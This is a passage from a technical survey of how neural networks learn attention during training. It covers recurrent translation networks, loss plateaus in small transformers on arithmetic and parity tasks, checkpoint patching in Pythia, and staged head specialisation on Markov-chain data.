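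The reverse experiment came out much weaker. The team took randomly initialised text classifiers and trained only their attention, leaving everything else fixed. On the IMDB reviews the resulting attention matched normal attention 9% of the time, against 53% for the probe trained under uniform attention. On a set of news articles the figures were 17% and 39%. A classifier can apparently learn which words matter without learning to attend, but it learns little about attention without the words. (This describes ordinary training. Other researchers have deliberately trained accurate classifiers to attend to irrelevant words.)

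### Copying the same 40 words

The theory also predicts a case in which learning fails. Suppose a network must copy lists of 40 words, and every list is a reordering of the same 40. Every input word then occurs with every output word in every example, so every entry in the count table is the same. Under uniform attention, the network can't learn that "apple" in the input corresponds to "apple" in the output.

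In 20 runs with different random starting values, the network sometimes failed to learn this task. It succeeded in all of 20 further runs, where each list contained 40 words drawn from a vocabulary of 60. A word in the input is then always in the output, while any other given word is there in 39 out of 59 cases, or 66%. This modest difference in the counts was enough for the network to learn the task. It had trouble again when each list reordered one of two sets of 40 words with no words in common, because the counts then distinguish the two sets but not the words within each set.

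One of the researchers had expected the copying to work every time until the theory suggested otherwise, so the result supports the theory more strongly than if the theory had been fitted to it afterwards. The theory still doesn't explain why some runs on identical vocabularies succeeded, but starting values evidently mattered. Snell and colleagues sorted initial attention parameters by whether a single head could learn when started from them, then built networks with eight heads. Training usually failed when all eight had bad starting values, but one good head was enough for it to succeed. Since one head can carry out the task, the extra heads helped by offering more chances of a good start.

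### Two assumptions that can fail

The argument assumes that information about a word stays in the hidden state at that word's position. The team tested this with 40-word sequences that a network had to classify by whether they contained a certain keyword. Under uniform attention, the probe was highest at the keyword's position at first, but at the last position after much longer training. A recurrent encoder can carry information forward, and uniform attention does not train it to keep the information in place. This may be why the agreement in the frozen networks declined after its peak.

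The other assumption is that attention can move freely to wherever the probe is high. To test it, Snell and colleagues replaced copying with a fixed shuffle, in which the first output might always be input word 17, the second word 4, and so on. The inputs and outputs contain the same words as in copying, so the count table is identical. The network learned to copy perfectly within 300 training steps but never learned the shuffle. Word knowledge gave it the same guidance about what to look for in both tasks, but recurrent networks move through a sequence in order much more easily than they jump around in it.

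### What the attention score is made of

Aitken and colleagues studied how finished networks produce that orderly movement. They split each hidden state into three parts. The position part is the average state at a given step over many different inputs. To get the word part, they subtract the position part and average what is left over all occurrences of a word. The remainder is whatever these two averages miss. With $\mu$, $\chi$ and $\Delta$ for the three parts, and superscripts for decoder and encoder, the attention score becomes

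$$d_t\cdot e_s=(\mu^D_t+\chi^D_y+\Delta^D_t)\cdot(\mu^E_s+\chi^E_x+\Delta^E_s)$$

Here $x$ is the source word at position $s$, and $y$ is the word the decoder has just received. Multiplying out the brackets gives nine dot products, each pairing one kind of information in the decoder with one kind in the encoder.

Their simplest task was one-to-one translation, such as replacing each letter with its place in the alphabet, so that B A C A D becomes 2 1 3 1 4. After training, the decoder state was almost entirely its position part, while the encoder state was the sum of a position part and a word part, roughly at right angles. Eight of the nine products are therefore close to zero, and the score reduces to $\mu^D_t\cdot\mu^E_s$. Over successive steps, the position parts of the encoder and decoder trace matching, roughly circular paths. They line up best when $t=s$, which produces the diagonal.

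Attention selects a position using only the position part of the encoder states. The attention sum then returns the encoder state at that position, say the one for A, and the word part of that state supplies the translation because it lines up with the output layer's vector for 1.

Other tasks produced a different balance:

| Task | Products that dominate the score | Attention map |
|---|---|---|
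| One-to-one translation | Position with position | Diagonal |
| The same, output reversed | Position with position | Diagonal in the other direction |
| Sorting letters alphabetically | Decoder remainder with encoder word part | Different for each input |
| eSCAN (commands to actions) | Position with position, over 77% | Close to diagonal |
| English to French | None of the nine | Close to diagonal |

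For reversed output, the network follows one of the two paths backwards, so the first decoder step lines up with the last encoder position. In sorting, position doesn't indicate where to attend, so the score depends on the letter at each source position and on information in the decoder's remainder, which presumably includes the next letter to output.

The commands in eSCAN mostly translate word by word, with a few exceptions. "Run left" becomes LTURN RUN, "run twice" becomes RUN RUN, and "and" produces no output. Two networks can produce the same output for "twice" in different ways. When a recurrent encoder reads "twice", its state retains information about the preceding verb and is nearly the same as if it had read "run" again. In a version without recurrence, which can't retain this information, the word component for "twice" points partly against the decoder's position component. This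 lowers the attention score at the position of "twice", so attention shifts to the next best match, the verb one position back.

English and French word order are similar enough to give a rough diagonal, but position explains much less of it than in eSCAN. Removing the position part from the encoder states for a given word reduced their variance by 90% or more in eSCAN, but in translation by only 8% with recurrence and 25% without it. In the recurrent network, position was still the largest contributor early in the sentence. That makes sense, since the French sentences were about 20% longer on average, and a word's position in one language is less useful for predicting its position in the other later in the sentence.

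This is compatible with the idea that word knowledge attracts attention, because word pairings can provide the training signal even if the finished network finds its place by position. Suppose a network has learned under uniform attention that A goes with 1. Whenever 1 is the next output, training raises the score at A's position. That position differs from list to list, but it always equals the output step, so the changes that link step to position should accumulate over many lists while the others average out. Aitken and colleagues looked only at trained networks. Applying the same decomposition to a series of checkpoints would show whether the position product grows in this way, and whether it does so after the network learns the word pairings.

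### Counting positions or matching content

A network that copies random letters has to locate the next letter without using its identity, which is what it has to predict. It can keep track of its position, or it can find the earlier occurrence of the last few letters it wrote and copy the one that followed. For a list without repeats, both methods produce the same sequential attention, so the map doesn't show which one the network uses.

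The two differ when tokens repeat. In copying A B A C, a network that has just written the first A and matches only that letter finds two As in the input, one followed by B and the other by C. A longer match would help here, but in a run of 500 identical letters no local match can show where to continue or when to stop. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) applies the same distinction to pretrained models, with separate copying tasks for sequences with and without repeated tokens, each in forward and reverse order.

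Current language models copy as if they keep their place by matching content rather than by counting positions. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three frontier models on strings of 1,000 tokens, made by repeating a short block and then flipping tokens at random. All three copied less accurately when more of the repetition remained intact. A system that counted positions would have no reason to do better on strings with more random flips, which are harder to describe. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models which copy random text almost perfectly often write too much or stop early on long runs of one letter.

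Wen and colleagues blame RoPE, the method most of these models use to represent position. RoPE makes it easy to attend a fixed distance back, but in copying, the distance to the source depends on the length of the list, so a head with a fixed lag works for only one length. The team instead gave each token a row and a column, starting a new row at every line break. The token to copy is then in the row above, at a fixed column offset. Single-layer networks trained this way copied strings up to 1,000 times longer than those in training.

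Guo and colleagues provide especially clear evidence of a network that counts. They built transformers that could encode the distance from a marker as its remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. This combination of remainders repeats only after 5,005 steps, the product of the four primes. Trained networks copied almost perfectly up to about that length, even when strings had many repeats. Just beyond it, accuracy on random and moderately repetitive strings dropped sharply, which content matching would not explain.

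Training on the same task can lead to either method. *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (2024) analyses a simple attention layer whose error has two low points, one where attention depends on position and one where it depends on meaning. Which is lower depends on the amount of training data and on how much the task relies on position and on meaning.

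### Does word knowledge still come first in transformers?

The experiments with frozen attention used recurrent networks. Several later analyses found a similar order of learning in small transformers, whose training the researchers could follow mathematically.

One such task is to decide whether a text contains both of two target words. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) jointly trained all the attention matrices and the output layers of a one-layer transformer. In the first phase, the output layers learned positive values for the target words and a negative value for a filler word present in every text, while attention barely changed. These values were enough to classify every training example correctly. With values of +2, +2 and −3, for example, a text with both targets sums to +1, a text with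 one of them to −1, and a text with neither to −3.

The loss was still large at that point because the margins were small. In the second phase, the attention and output layers changed together. The attention scores between the two target words rose, their scores with the filler word fell, and the loss dropped nearly to zero. An experiment on synthetic data followed the same course. Unlike copying, this task can be answered correctly with uniform attention, which makes it easier in one important respect.

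Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied a case where attention is indispensable. The correct output depends on only one of $n$ source vectors, each with $d$ entries, and the network has to learn both which vector matters and how to transform it. Let $w$ be the progress of the output weights towards the correct transformation, and $a$ the lead of the relevant position's attention score over the others. Both start at zero. Early in training they follow

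$$\frac{dw}{d\tau}=k(1+a),\qquad \frac{da}{d\tau}=k\,w,\qquad k=\frac{1}{n\sqrt d}$$

where $\tau$ is training time. At the first moment $a$ doesn't change at all, because its rate is proportional to $w$. The solution is $w=\sinh(k\tau)$ and $a=\cosh(k\tau)-1$, so when $w$ has reached 0.1, $a$ is only 0.005. After that, each speeds up the other, and the loss falls suddenly after a long plateau. Because $k$ shrinks as $n$ grows, a sequence twice as long roughly doubles the plateau. In a standard two-layer transformer the plateau also lengthened with the sequence, though somewhat less than in proportion.

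The same team tested the causal claim by making one vector appear at the relevant position in the training data more often than chance. The network learned the correct transformation for that vector sooner, and its attention moved to the right position earlier, which helped it learn all the other vectors. The plateau was shorter even on test data without the repetition. Learning one association faster therefore makes attention shift earlier, at least in this model. The model greatly simplifies attention, using one freely adjustable score per position, so it builds in the second of the two assumptions that failed in the shuffling task.

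A theory for ordinary text came from Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*. They analysed transformers with attention layers only, starting from very small weights, and derived the largest term in each set of weights after $\tau$ training steps with step size $\eta$. For many small steps these terms grow as follows:

| Weights | Growth | What they encode at first |
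|---|---|---|
| Output | $\tau\eta$ | Which token directly follows which |
| Value | $\tau^2\eta^2/2$ | Which tokens appear earlier in the text, combined with which follow |
| Attention | $\tau^4\eta^4/8$ | How well one token helps predict what comes after another |

Doubling the number of steps multiplies these terms by 2, 4 and 16, so attention starts last and then catches up quickly. The terms multiply matrices of different sizes, so the table compares growth rates, not the weights themselves. In this theory, attention to particular distances, such as one token back, grows at the same rate as attention to particular tokens, so neither develops first. The network builds both from the word associations it has already learned.

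The predictions held up well in a three-layer network trained on simple children's stories. With a small step size, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights (1 means the same direction) stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. With a step size ten times larger, it was still above 0.7 at the end, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. The associations are easy to recognise, such as "red" with "truck" and "balloon", and "fish" with "pond" and "lake".

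Im and colleagues then compared the theory with checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, an open language model. Early in training, the token relationships in its attention weights closely matched the predicted ones in every layer except the first. Later they diverged from the predictions, starting in the earlier layers. This is good evidence that attention in a real language model starts from word associations in the text, but weaker evidence about which weights grew first, because the comparison measures only what the weights encode.

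Attention sometimes passes through an intermediate pattern between uniform and the useful position. In the small transformer studied in *Focus and Dilution* (2026), the token vectors first moved in a common direction. The query and key matrices then grew while the other parameters stayed almost fixed, and between steps 350 and 550 every position increased its attention to the first token. The network began to distinguish between tokens only after that.

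Attention can be hard to learn even when it starts changing late. In the model of Zucchet and colleagues, the output weights change first but learn slowly while attention is uniform, so each slows the other. In Gopalani and Hu's window-sum tasks, attention was the bottleneck.

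## Window sums and parities: does attention change before the loss falls?

Gopalani and Hu knew the correct attention map for each of their arithmetic tasks, so they could measure how close a small transformer's attention was to it during the loss plateau, when the error barely falls. They found that attention was already moving towards the correct map during this plateau.

### Summing neighbouring numbers

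In the main task, the moving-window sum, the network reads 16 numbers, each from 1 to 16, followed by a separator, then writes 16 numbers. The first output copies the first input. Each later output is the sum of the input in the same position and the one before it, modulo 17 (the remainder after dividing by 17). If the inputs begin 3, 5, 16, the outputs begin 3, 8, 4, because 5 + 16 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 4.

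The transformer has one layer and one head. With linear attention, each weight is simply the product of a query and a key:

$$A_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j,\qquad z_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,v_j$$

The feed-forward layer after attention is a small network that processes each position separately. Every training step uses 256 new random sequences, so memorising examples doesn't help.

To write output $i$, the network needs inputs $i$ and $i-1$. In the self-attention grid, the correct cells therefore form two adjacent stripes, 16 and 17 places below the main diagonal. The attention progress measure (APM) is the share of the total weight that falls on these cells, whose set is $\Omega$:

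$$\text{APM}=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}|A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)}|A_{ij}|}$$

While writing the 16 outputs, the network can attend to 392 cells, 31 of which are correct. A map with equal weight on every cell would therefore score about 0.08, and a perfect map would score 1.

### What happens on the plateau

The network quickly learns to copy the first number, and after that the loss hardly moves. In the first 50 steps, the share of outputs that match the next output rises to about 0.8, compared with about 0.06 for numbers picked at random. The hidden states at different output positions also become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (excluding the first position, which the network gets right).

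The states entering the attention layer don't become parallel in this way, so the similarity arises in attention. A plausible reason is that when attention is diffuse, neighbouring output positions receive almost the same mixture of inputs, which leaves the later layers with little information to tell them apart. Gopalani and Hu leave the cause open, but they did rule out that the network was imitating repeats in its training data. In a task where two successive outputs are never equal, the network still used only a few different numbers during the plateau.

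The attention progress measure rises from near 0 to about 0.8 over training. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely falls, but the measure climbs noticeably, and the repeats and the similarity decline. The loss drops suddenly afterwards.

The arithmetic of the task helps explain why the loss reveals so little. Suppose the network has found one of the two inputs it needs, say a 5. The other input is never 0, so the sum modulo 17 can't be 5, but the remaining 16 values are equally likely. Ruling out one of 17 values lowers the best possible loss on that output only from about 2.83 to 2.77. Even with both inputs, the network still has to learn to add them modulo 17.

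The measure also stays below 1. A network that solves the task still puts about a fifth of its attention weight outside the correct cells, so attention outside those cells doesn't have to cause errors.

### Maps for longer sums

In another task, a similar network adds two numbers of up to four digits and writes the answer starting with the units digit. For 4785 + 1638 = 6423, it has to write 3, 2, 4, 6, 0. During the plateau it gets only the final 0 right, which is the last carry and can only be 0 or 1.

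The trained network attends to the relevant digit of each number, and somewhat less to the preceding digits, which could help it work out carries. As it writes the answer in reverse, its largest attention weights move from right to left through each number. This is the order of addition on paper, and the reversed output more or less forces it.

The map is more informative for prefix sums, where each output is the total of all inputs so far, again modulo 17. A network could compute each total from scratch, which would require attending to every input so far, or it could add the newest input to its previous output. The trained network attends to the newest input and the previous output, which suggests that it keeps a running total.

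The loss plateaued only very briefly on simple copying and reversal. Each output in these tasks depends on one input, so the loss falls as soon as the model attends to the right position.

### Changing attention during training

To test whether early changes in attention affect the length of the plateau, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention weights in the correct cells by a constant. They did this from a chosen training step onwards, for every output except the first. Multiplying by 10 from the start made the network learn sooner, and the similarity between hidden states peaked only briefly, at about 0.6. Starting at step 25, 50 or 75 also helped. Multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened the plateau and increased repetition.

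Multiplying by 10 is a large hint. If the weights started equal, it would raise the correct share from 8% to about 45%. The weights in linear attention don't have to sum to 1, so the multiplication also makes the attention layer's output larger, which might speed up learning by itself. Multiplying the same number of wrong cells by 10 would be a useful control.

The transplant experiments avoid this problem. Gopalani and Hu took parts of a finished network, held them fixed, and trained everything else again from random values:

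| Parts taken from the finished network | Result |
|---|---|
| Embeddings, normalisation before attention, query and key matrices | No plateau |
| The same, plus the value and output matrices of the attention layer | No plateau, slightly faster |
| Feed-forward layer | Plateau remains |
| Embeddings | Plateau remains |

The last row matters because a working attention map also depends on the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token and position before the first layer. The embeddings aren't enough without the trained query and key matrices, so the result is mostly due to attention.

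This is strong evidence that attention is the bottleneck in this task. But it seems to conflict with the finding that translation networks learn word knowledge before attention. If attention can only be learned after the output layers, a trained feed-forward layer should help.

In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) studied the order of learning in the simpler task of deciding whether a string contains a particular symbol from an alphabet of 50. Their network has softmax attention, with one adjustable score and one output weight per symbol. As in the model of Zucchet and colleagues, attention receives no training signal until the output weights have learned something.

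In ordinary training, the target symbol's output weight pulled ahead first. Its lead in attention, on a scale where 1 is complete, passed 0.1 at step 31 and 0.9 at step 127. Han and Ghoshdastidar then trained the two parts separately:

| Training order | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.50 |
| Output weights only | 0.86 |
| One attention step, then output weights | 0.76 |
| One output step, then one large attention step | 1.00 |
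| Both together | 1.00 |

They also proved that a single attention step from uniform attention, followed by any amount of output training, must fail for at least one target symbol. The order mattered less when a four-head network had to check for two symbols. Training attention alone reached 94% on that task, possibly because some heads happened to start with useful output weights.

Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that attention's late start may help explain abrupt learning of the kind Gopalani and Hu observed. The transplants don't contradict this, because attention can be the slowest part to learn and still depend on another part to get started. Han and Ghoshdastidar also count the attention layer's value matrix among the output weights, but in the window-sum experiment the trained feed-forward layer received its input through new embeddings and a new value matrix, and it probably couldn't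 use that input. Transplanting everything except the query and key matrices would be a fairer test.

### Parities of three bits

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, studies a task with even less reward for partial progress. The network reads 16 bits and writes 16 more. Each output depends on its own three inputs, which stay the same throughout training, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. For example, if the three bits are 1, 0 and 1, the output is 0. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and knowing two of the right ones gives no information about the output.

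The one-layer transformer has eight heads and softmax attention. Its total loss falls in jumps, each corresponding to one output bit, and the order varies between runs. Networks trained on Markov chains also learn positions in stages. For one bit, two of the transformer's heads had roughly uniform maps at step 2,500, and by step 3,000 they had jointly learned which three inputs to attend to. Their entropy fell together with the loss on that bit, so the maps gave no obvious early warning.

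Baherwani and colleagues then added a constant to the attention scores of the correct positions before the softmax, which made those positions easy to find. The network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. In a harder version with eight relevant inputs per output, a network without the added constant made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a network with it finished in under 1,000.

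The hard part was finding the relevant bits rather than computing their parity. With 32 input bits, the networks almost always failed unless the output depended on a single bit or on all 32. When it depended on all 32, equal attention to every input was already correct, and the network only had to tell odd totals from even ones, which it could evidently do.

The difficulty also depends on how the network finds the positions. MLP-Mixer, which replaces queries and keys with a learned mixture of positions that is the same for every input, learned the parities about ten times faster than the transformer. It did worse on cellular automata, where each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. On that task, the transformer's plateau grew longer as the rows did, but the number of possible rules mostly didn't affect it. Adding a constant to the correct attention scores cut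 the plateau to about 100 steps at every row length.

More heads helped in both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern independently, so more heads improve the odds that one finds it. Earlier work on parities makes a purely random search less likely. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of networks, most of them without attention, to find the relevant bits in a longer string. A random search would sometimes succeed unusually early, but none of a million runs with random starting values did. Beyond a certain size, making the networks larger no longer sped up learning.

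Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that training can gradually strengthen the weights of the relevant bits while the error stays close to chance. In one idealised network, the error stays at or above 49% for almost all the time before training succeeds. A sudden fall in the loss can therefore be the end of a gradual process, even for parities.

### Borrowing attention from a later checkpoint

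Gopalani and Hu looked for signs of the same plateau in language models. They had Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, write eight tokens in reply to each of 100 school science questions. In untrained models, the average similarity between the hidden states for those tokens was 0.4 to 0.65. Within a few training steps it was above 0.9, and many replies repeated one token, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, another open language model, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600.

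These checks show that the repetition and the parallel hidden states also occur outside toy tasks, but they cover only outputs and hidden states, so they can't establish that attention causes either one in language models.

Baherwani and colleagues tested attention in Pythia more directly. They used models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and trained each size ten times from different random starting values. In one task, the prompt contains a string and then the same string without its last token, which the model has to supply. At both 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned the task, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied considerably between runs of the same size.

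The probability of the correct token typically jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. To test whether attention caused the jump, the team ran the earlier checkpoint but replaced one head's attention map with its map from the later checkpoint. The head still mixed the earlier checkpoint's value vectors. The team tried each head this way, then patched the most effective ones together, up to 16 at a time, which recovered most of the improvement.

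The result also held for three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and finishing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". In the last task, one head put much of its weight on "John" at the earlier checkpoint and most of it on "Mary" at the later one.

Attention maps from before and after the jump can show only that attention and performance changed in the same interval. Patching shows that the earlier network could already turn the right attention into the right answer, so its value vectors and later layers were good enough. For the repeated string, this required at least two kinds of head, one that attends to the previous token and one that copies, a combination typical of induction heads.

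The later network computed the patched-in map with queries and keys that depend on its embeddings and lower layers, so the map reflects what those components learned too. Most of a copying task is finding the right token, and the map already supplies its position. The experiment therefore shows that finding the token was the hard part, but not which parameters had to change for the network to find it. Patching early maps into the later checkpoint would show whether the new attention is necessary.

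The choice of heads is another reason for some caution, because the team picked the 16 that helped most on a given prompt, which favours heads that happen to suit that prompt. Across different prompts for the copying task, the chosen sets in the largest models overlapped by 0.23 on average (shared heads divided by all heads in either set), against 0.05 for random choices. In one run the overlap was only 0.07. The team also left out heads whose weight on the first token had increased for every query, because many of the most effective heads in early checkpoints were turning into attention sinks.

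### Gradual or abrupt?

In the window-sum network, attention improves gradually and ahead of the loss. In the parity network and in Pythia, the change looks abrupt and coincides with the jump in performance. One reason may be the choice of measure, because entropy responds slowly when attention starts out uniform. Suppose a row has 16 inputs, three of them correct, and weight moves evenly from the wrong inputs to the right ones:

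| Weight on the three correct inputs | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 2.77 | 2.76 | 2.52 | 2.03 | 1.10 |
| Progress by weight | 0% | 8% | 38% | 69% | 100% |
| Progress by entropy | 0% | 1% | 15% | 45% | 100% |

Entropy has fallen only 15% of the way by the time the correct inputs have half the weight. Baherwani and colleagues also sum the entropy of all 16 output rows, so early movement in one row is easy to miss. Applying Gopalani and Hu's measure to the parity network would show whether attention was improving before step 2,500.

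In the window-sum network, individual attention rows must make some progress that doesn't yet improve the answers. If the network learned each output abruptly but at a different time, the attention measure would rise smoothly when averaged over the 16 outputs. But the loss is averaged over the same outputs, so it would fall smoothly too. Instead, it stays flat while the attention measure rises.

The type of attention probably matters too. As in the translation networks, the gradient of a softmax score is proportional to the position's current weight, so a position with little weight gains more slowly at first and then faster. Linear attention lacks this factor, although its queries and keys still have to grow together.

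Gopalani and Hu chose linear attention because softmax was already suspected of causing plateaus in the loss. In *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) gave transformers pictures with two digits and two items of clothing. The network had to name one item if the digits matched and the other if they didn't. The networks learned to recognise clothing but picked an item at random for hundreds of epochs, then suddenly learned to compare the digits, though some never did.

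Hoffmann and colleagues traced the delay to very small gradients caused by softmax, and shortened it by rescaling the scores. Before the breakthrough, attention was on the wrong parts of the picture, though it was neither uniform nor extremely concentrated. The window-sum results show that a plateau can occur without softmax, but Gopalani and Hu found a longer one when they put softmax back. Tracking their measure at the same training steps with and without softmax would isolate softmax's effect on timing.

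*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine runs to the original Pythia run at each of the five sizes, making ten per size. The biggest problem for Pythia is the spacing of the public checkpoints, which come at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps. At about 2 million tokens per step, the later checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart.

Attention can change a lot in 1,000 steps. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), one head in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model gave 0.009 of its attention at step 2,000 to the position it would later favour, and 0.849 at step 3,000. These measurements don't show whether the change was sudden or steady. More closely spaced checkpoints sometimes record a change partway through. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports a score for attention to the previous token of 0.37 at step 512 and 0.95 at step 1,000 in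 both of the Pythia models it examines.

The first OLMo models are less useful for this purpose. They also have checkpoints every 1,000 steps, but the earliest comes after 4 billion tokens of training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) suggests that this is probably too late to catch induction heads forming. Baherwani and colleagues trained their own 160-million-parameter models and tested the models' abilities every ten steps. Saving attention maps that often would show whether the change in Pythia is really abrupt.

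Spacing can't fully explain the parity results, because the team plotted entropy throughout the period in which it fell. More likely explanations are entropy's slow response, the effect of softmax, and the task itself, which gives no reward for finding only two of the three inputs.

### Knowing the answer in advance

The list of correct cells for window sums assumes one algorithm, but a network could also compute each sum from its previous output by adding the new input and subtracting the one that has left the window. If the previous output is 8, the new input is 16 and the departing input is 3, the next output is 8 + 16 − 3 = 21, or 4 modulo 17. Such a network would be equally accurate, but most of its attention weight could lie outside $\Omega$. This is plausible because the prefix-sum network does use its previous output.

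Entropy can be computed without a list of correct cells, but it doesn't show where a head attends. Baherwani and colleagues therefore had to compare the maps with the known inputs for each parity before they could interpret a fall in entropy as progress. In Pythia they had no correct map, so they used the later checkpoint for comparison, which is possible only once the model has acquired the ability.

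Barak and colleagues tracked progress by recording the largest change in any single weight since the start of training, which doesn't require knowing the solution. This measure distinguished a network that was gradually learning a parity from one trained on noise, even while the loss was flat, but it can't be used to identify the algorithm.

Measures of hidden progress outside attention have a similar limitation. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition, and used simple classifiers to look for intermediate results in the hidden states. The classifiers detected carries in the early digits before the loss dropped. Removing the carry information from a fully trained network that adds 16-bit numbers raised its loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while removing a random direction barely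 changed it. This shows that the trained network uses carries, but not that it used them during the plateau. Naidu and colleagues took their list of intermediate results from standard algorithms, so the classifiers would miss progress in a network that was learning to add another way.

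## Markov chains: heads learn the most informative positions first

If attention moves from near positions to distant ones during training, the network may be learning the near positions first because they are near or because they best predict the output. These explanations are hard to separate in most natural sequences, where the near positions are also the most predictive. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained transformers on artificial sequences in which they could set how much each position mattered.

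The sequences are Markov chains, random sequences in which the next token depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones, in this case 12. The 12 tokens fall into three groups by lag, the number of places before the next token: 1 to 4, 5 to 8 and 9 to 12. In the main experiment, the nearest group has the most influence and the furthest the least.

### Twelve positions in three groups

There are 50 different tokens, and $x_t$ is a vector with a 1 in the entry for the token at position $t$ and 0 in the other 49. To choose the next token, the generating program averages the four token vectors in each group, multiplies each average by a matrix belonging to that group, and adds up the three results. This gives a score for each of the 50 tokens. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, from which the program draws the next token:

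$$x_{t+1}\sim\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{3}A_k\,\frac14\sum_{i\in I_k}x_{t+1-i}\Big)$$

The set $I_k$ contains the four lags of group $k$. Each $A_k$ is a random orthogonal matrix (one that preserves lengths) multiplied by a scale, and these scales set the importance of the groups:

| Group | Lags | Scale of $A_k$ | Typical effect of one token on the odds of a given next token |
|---|---|---|---|
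| 1 | 1 to 4 | 28.9 | Multiplies or divides them by 2.8 |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | 17 | Multiplies or divides them by 1.8 |
| 3 | 9 to 12 | 10 | Multiplies or divides them by 1.4 |

The transformer has one layer with three heads. It trained on 9,000 sequences, each with 12 random starting tokens followed by 20 drawn from the formula. One solution is to give each group its own head, which attends equally to the group's four positions and whose value matrix serves as $A_k$. The task doesn't determine which head should take which group.

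### The heads begin on the same group

| Training step | Where the three heads attend |
|---|---|
| 0 | Evenly over all available positions |
| 60 | All three mostly to lags 1 to 4, one of them slightly to lags 5 to 8 |
| 300 | Two to lags 1 to 4, one to lags 5 to 8 |
| 1,000 | Each to a different group |

Yüksel and colleagues call the early crowding the competitive phase and the later division of labour the cooperative phase.

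In the self-attention map, each group is a band of four adjacent stripes. The first band includes the main diagonal, because each query is at lag 1 from the token it predicts. The diagonal is fainter than the rest of its band, although its token matters as much as the other three. The network also receives that token through the skip connection, which carries each position's vector past the attention layer, so it relies less on attention for that token.

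To find out whether the network had also learned how to use the tokens it attends to, the team trained other transformers that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. They compared predictions using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The unrestricted network's predictions first approached those of the 4-token model, then the 8-token model, then the 12-token model. The team also compared its predictions with versions of the true formula that used one group, two groups or all three, and the predictions approached these versions in the same order.

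The network therefore learns each group's matrix at about the same time as it learns to attend to that group. This is better evidence of a staged algorithm than the attention maps alone, because the comparison uses only the network's output.

With smaller training sets, the network went through fewer stages, and with little enough data, it learned to use only the most important positions. A final attention map concentrated on near positions can therefore reflect a shortage of data, even when distant positions carry useful information.

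In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) found a similar dependence on data in small versions of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained the models from scratch on datasets of different sizes and measured how often the best head's strongest attention weight linked a word to its grammatical parent, such as a noun to its verb. This proportion rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes.

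In their mathematical model of the process, heads recover the strongest signals first and weaker ones as the amount of data grows. But with few examples and weak regularisation (a penalty on large weights), heads can also come to differ by fitting chance patterns in the training sample. Their maps then look specialised, although the differences don't improve predictions on new data. The transformers with restricted views help guard against mistaking such differences for useful specialisation, because they show that each new pattern comes with better predictions.

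### Near, or informative?

In the main experiment, both explanations predict the same maps. They make opposite predictions when the furthest group is the most important, and Yüksel and colleagues also tested that case. The most important lags were 13 and 14, followed by 9 to 12, and then 1 to 8. Attention again developed in order of importance, starting with the furthest group and adding nearer ones later.

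This is strong evidence against the idea that networks must learn near positions first, but it doesn't rule out a weaker preference for them, because the run changed the group sizes as well as their order. Each of the two furthest tokens made up half of its group's average, while each of the eight nearest made up an eighth. If the scales were the same as before, one token in the most important group had nearly 12 times the influence of one in the least important group, compared with 2.9 times in the main experiment. A gap that large could hide a modest advantage for near positions.

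The stages were generally easier to see in the reversed version. Yüksel and colleagues take this as a sign that the order of the sequence affects learning, but the wider gap in influence might also explain it.

They also varied the gap in importance between groups, using a simplified transformer with two positions per group. When each group was 1.3 times as important as the next, there were still three stages, but they overlapped. When all three groups were equally important, the network learned one group first and then the other two together. Equal importance favours no group, so repeating this case from many random starts would be a good way to measure a preference for near positions. If the network learned the nearest group first much more than a third of the time, nearness itself would matter.

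The most informative positions aren't always obvious. In another run, the most important group covered lags 5 to 8, the next 3 to 6 and the last 1 to 4, so lags 5 and 6 belonged to two groups, each with its own matrix. Networks with three heads learned these patterns in a different order from networks with four, so importance in the data didn't fully determine the order in which the maps appeared.

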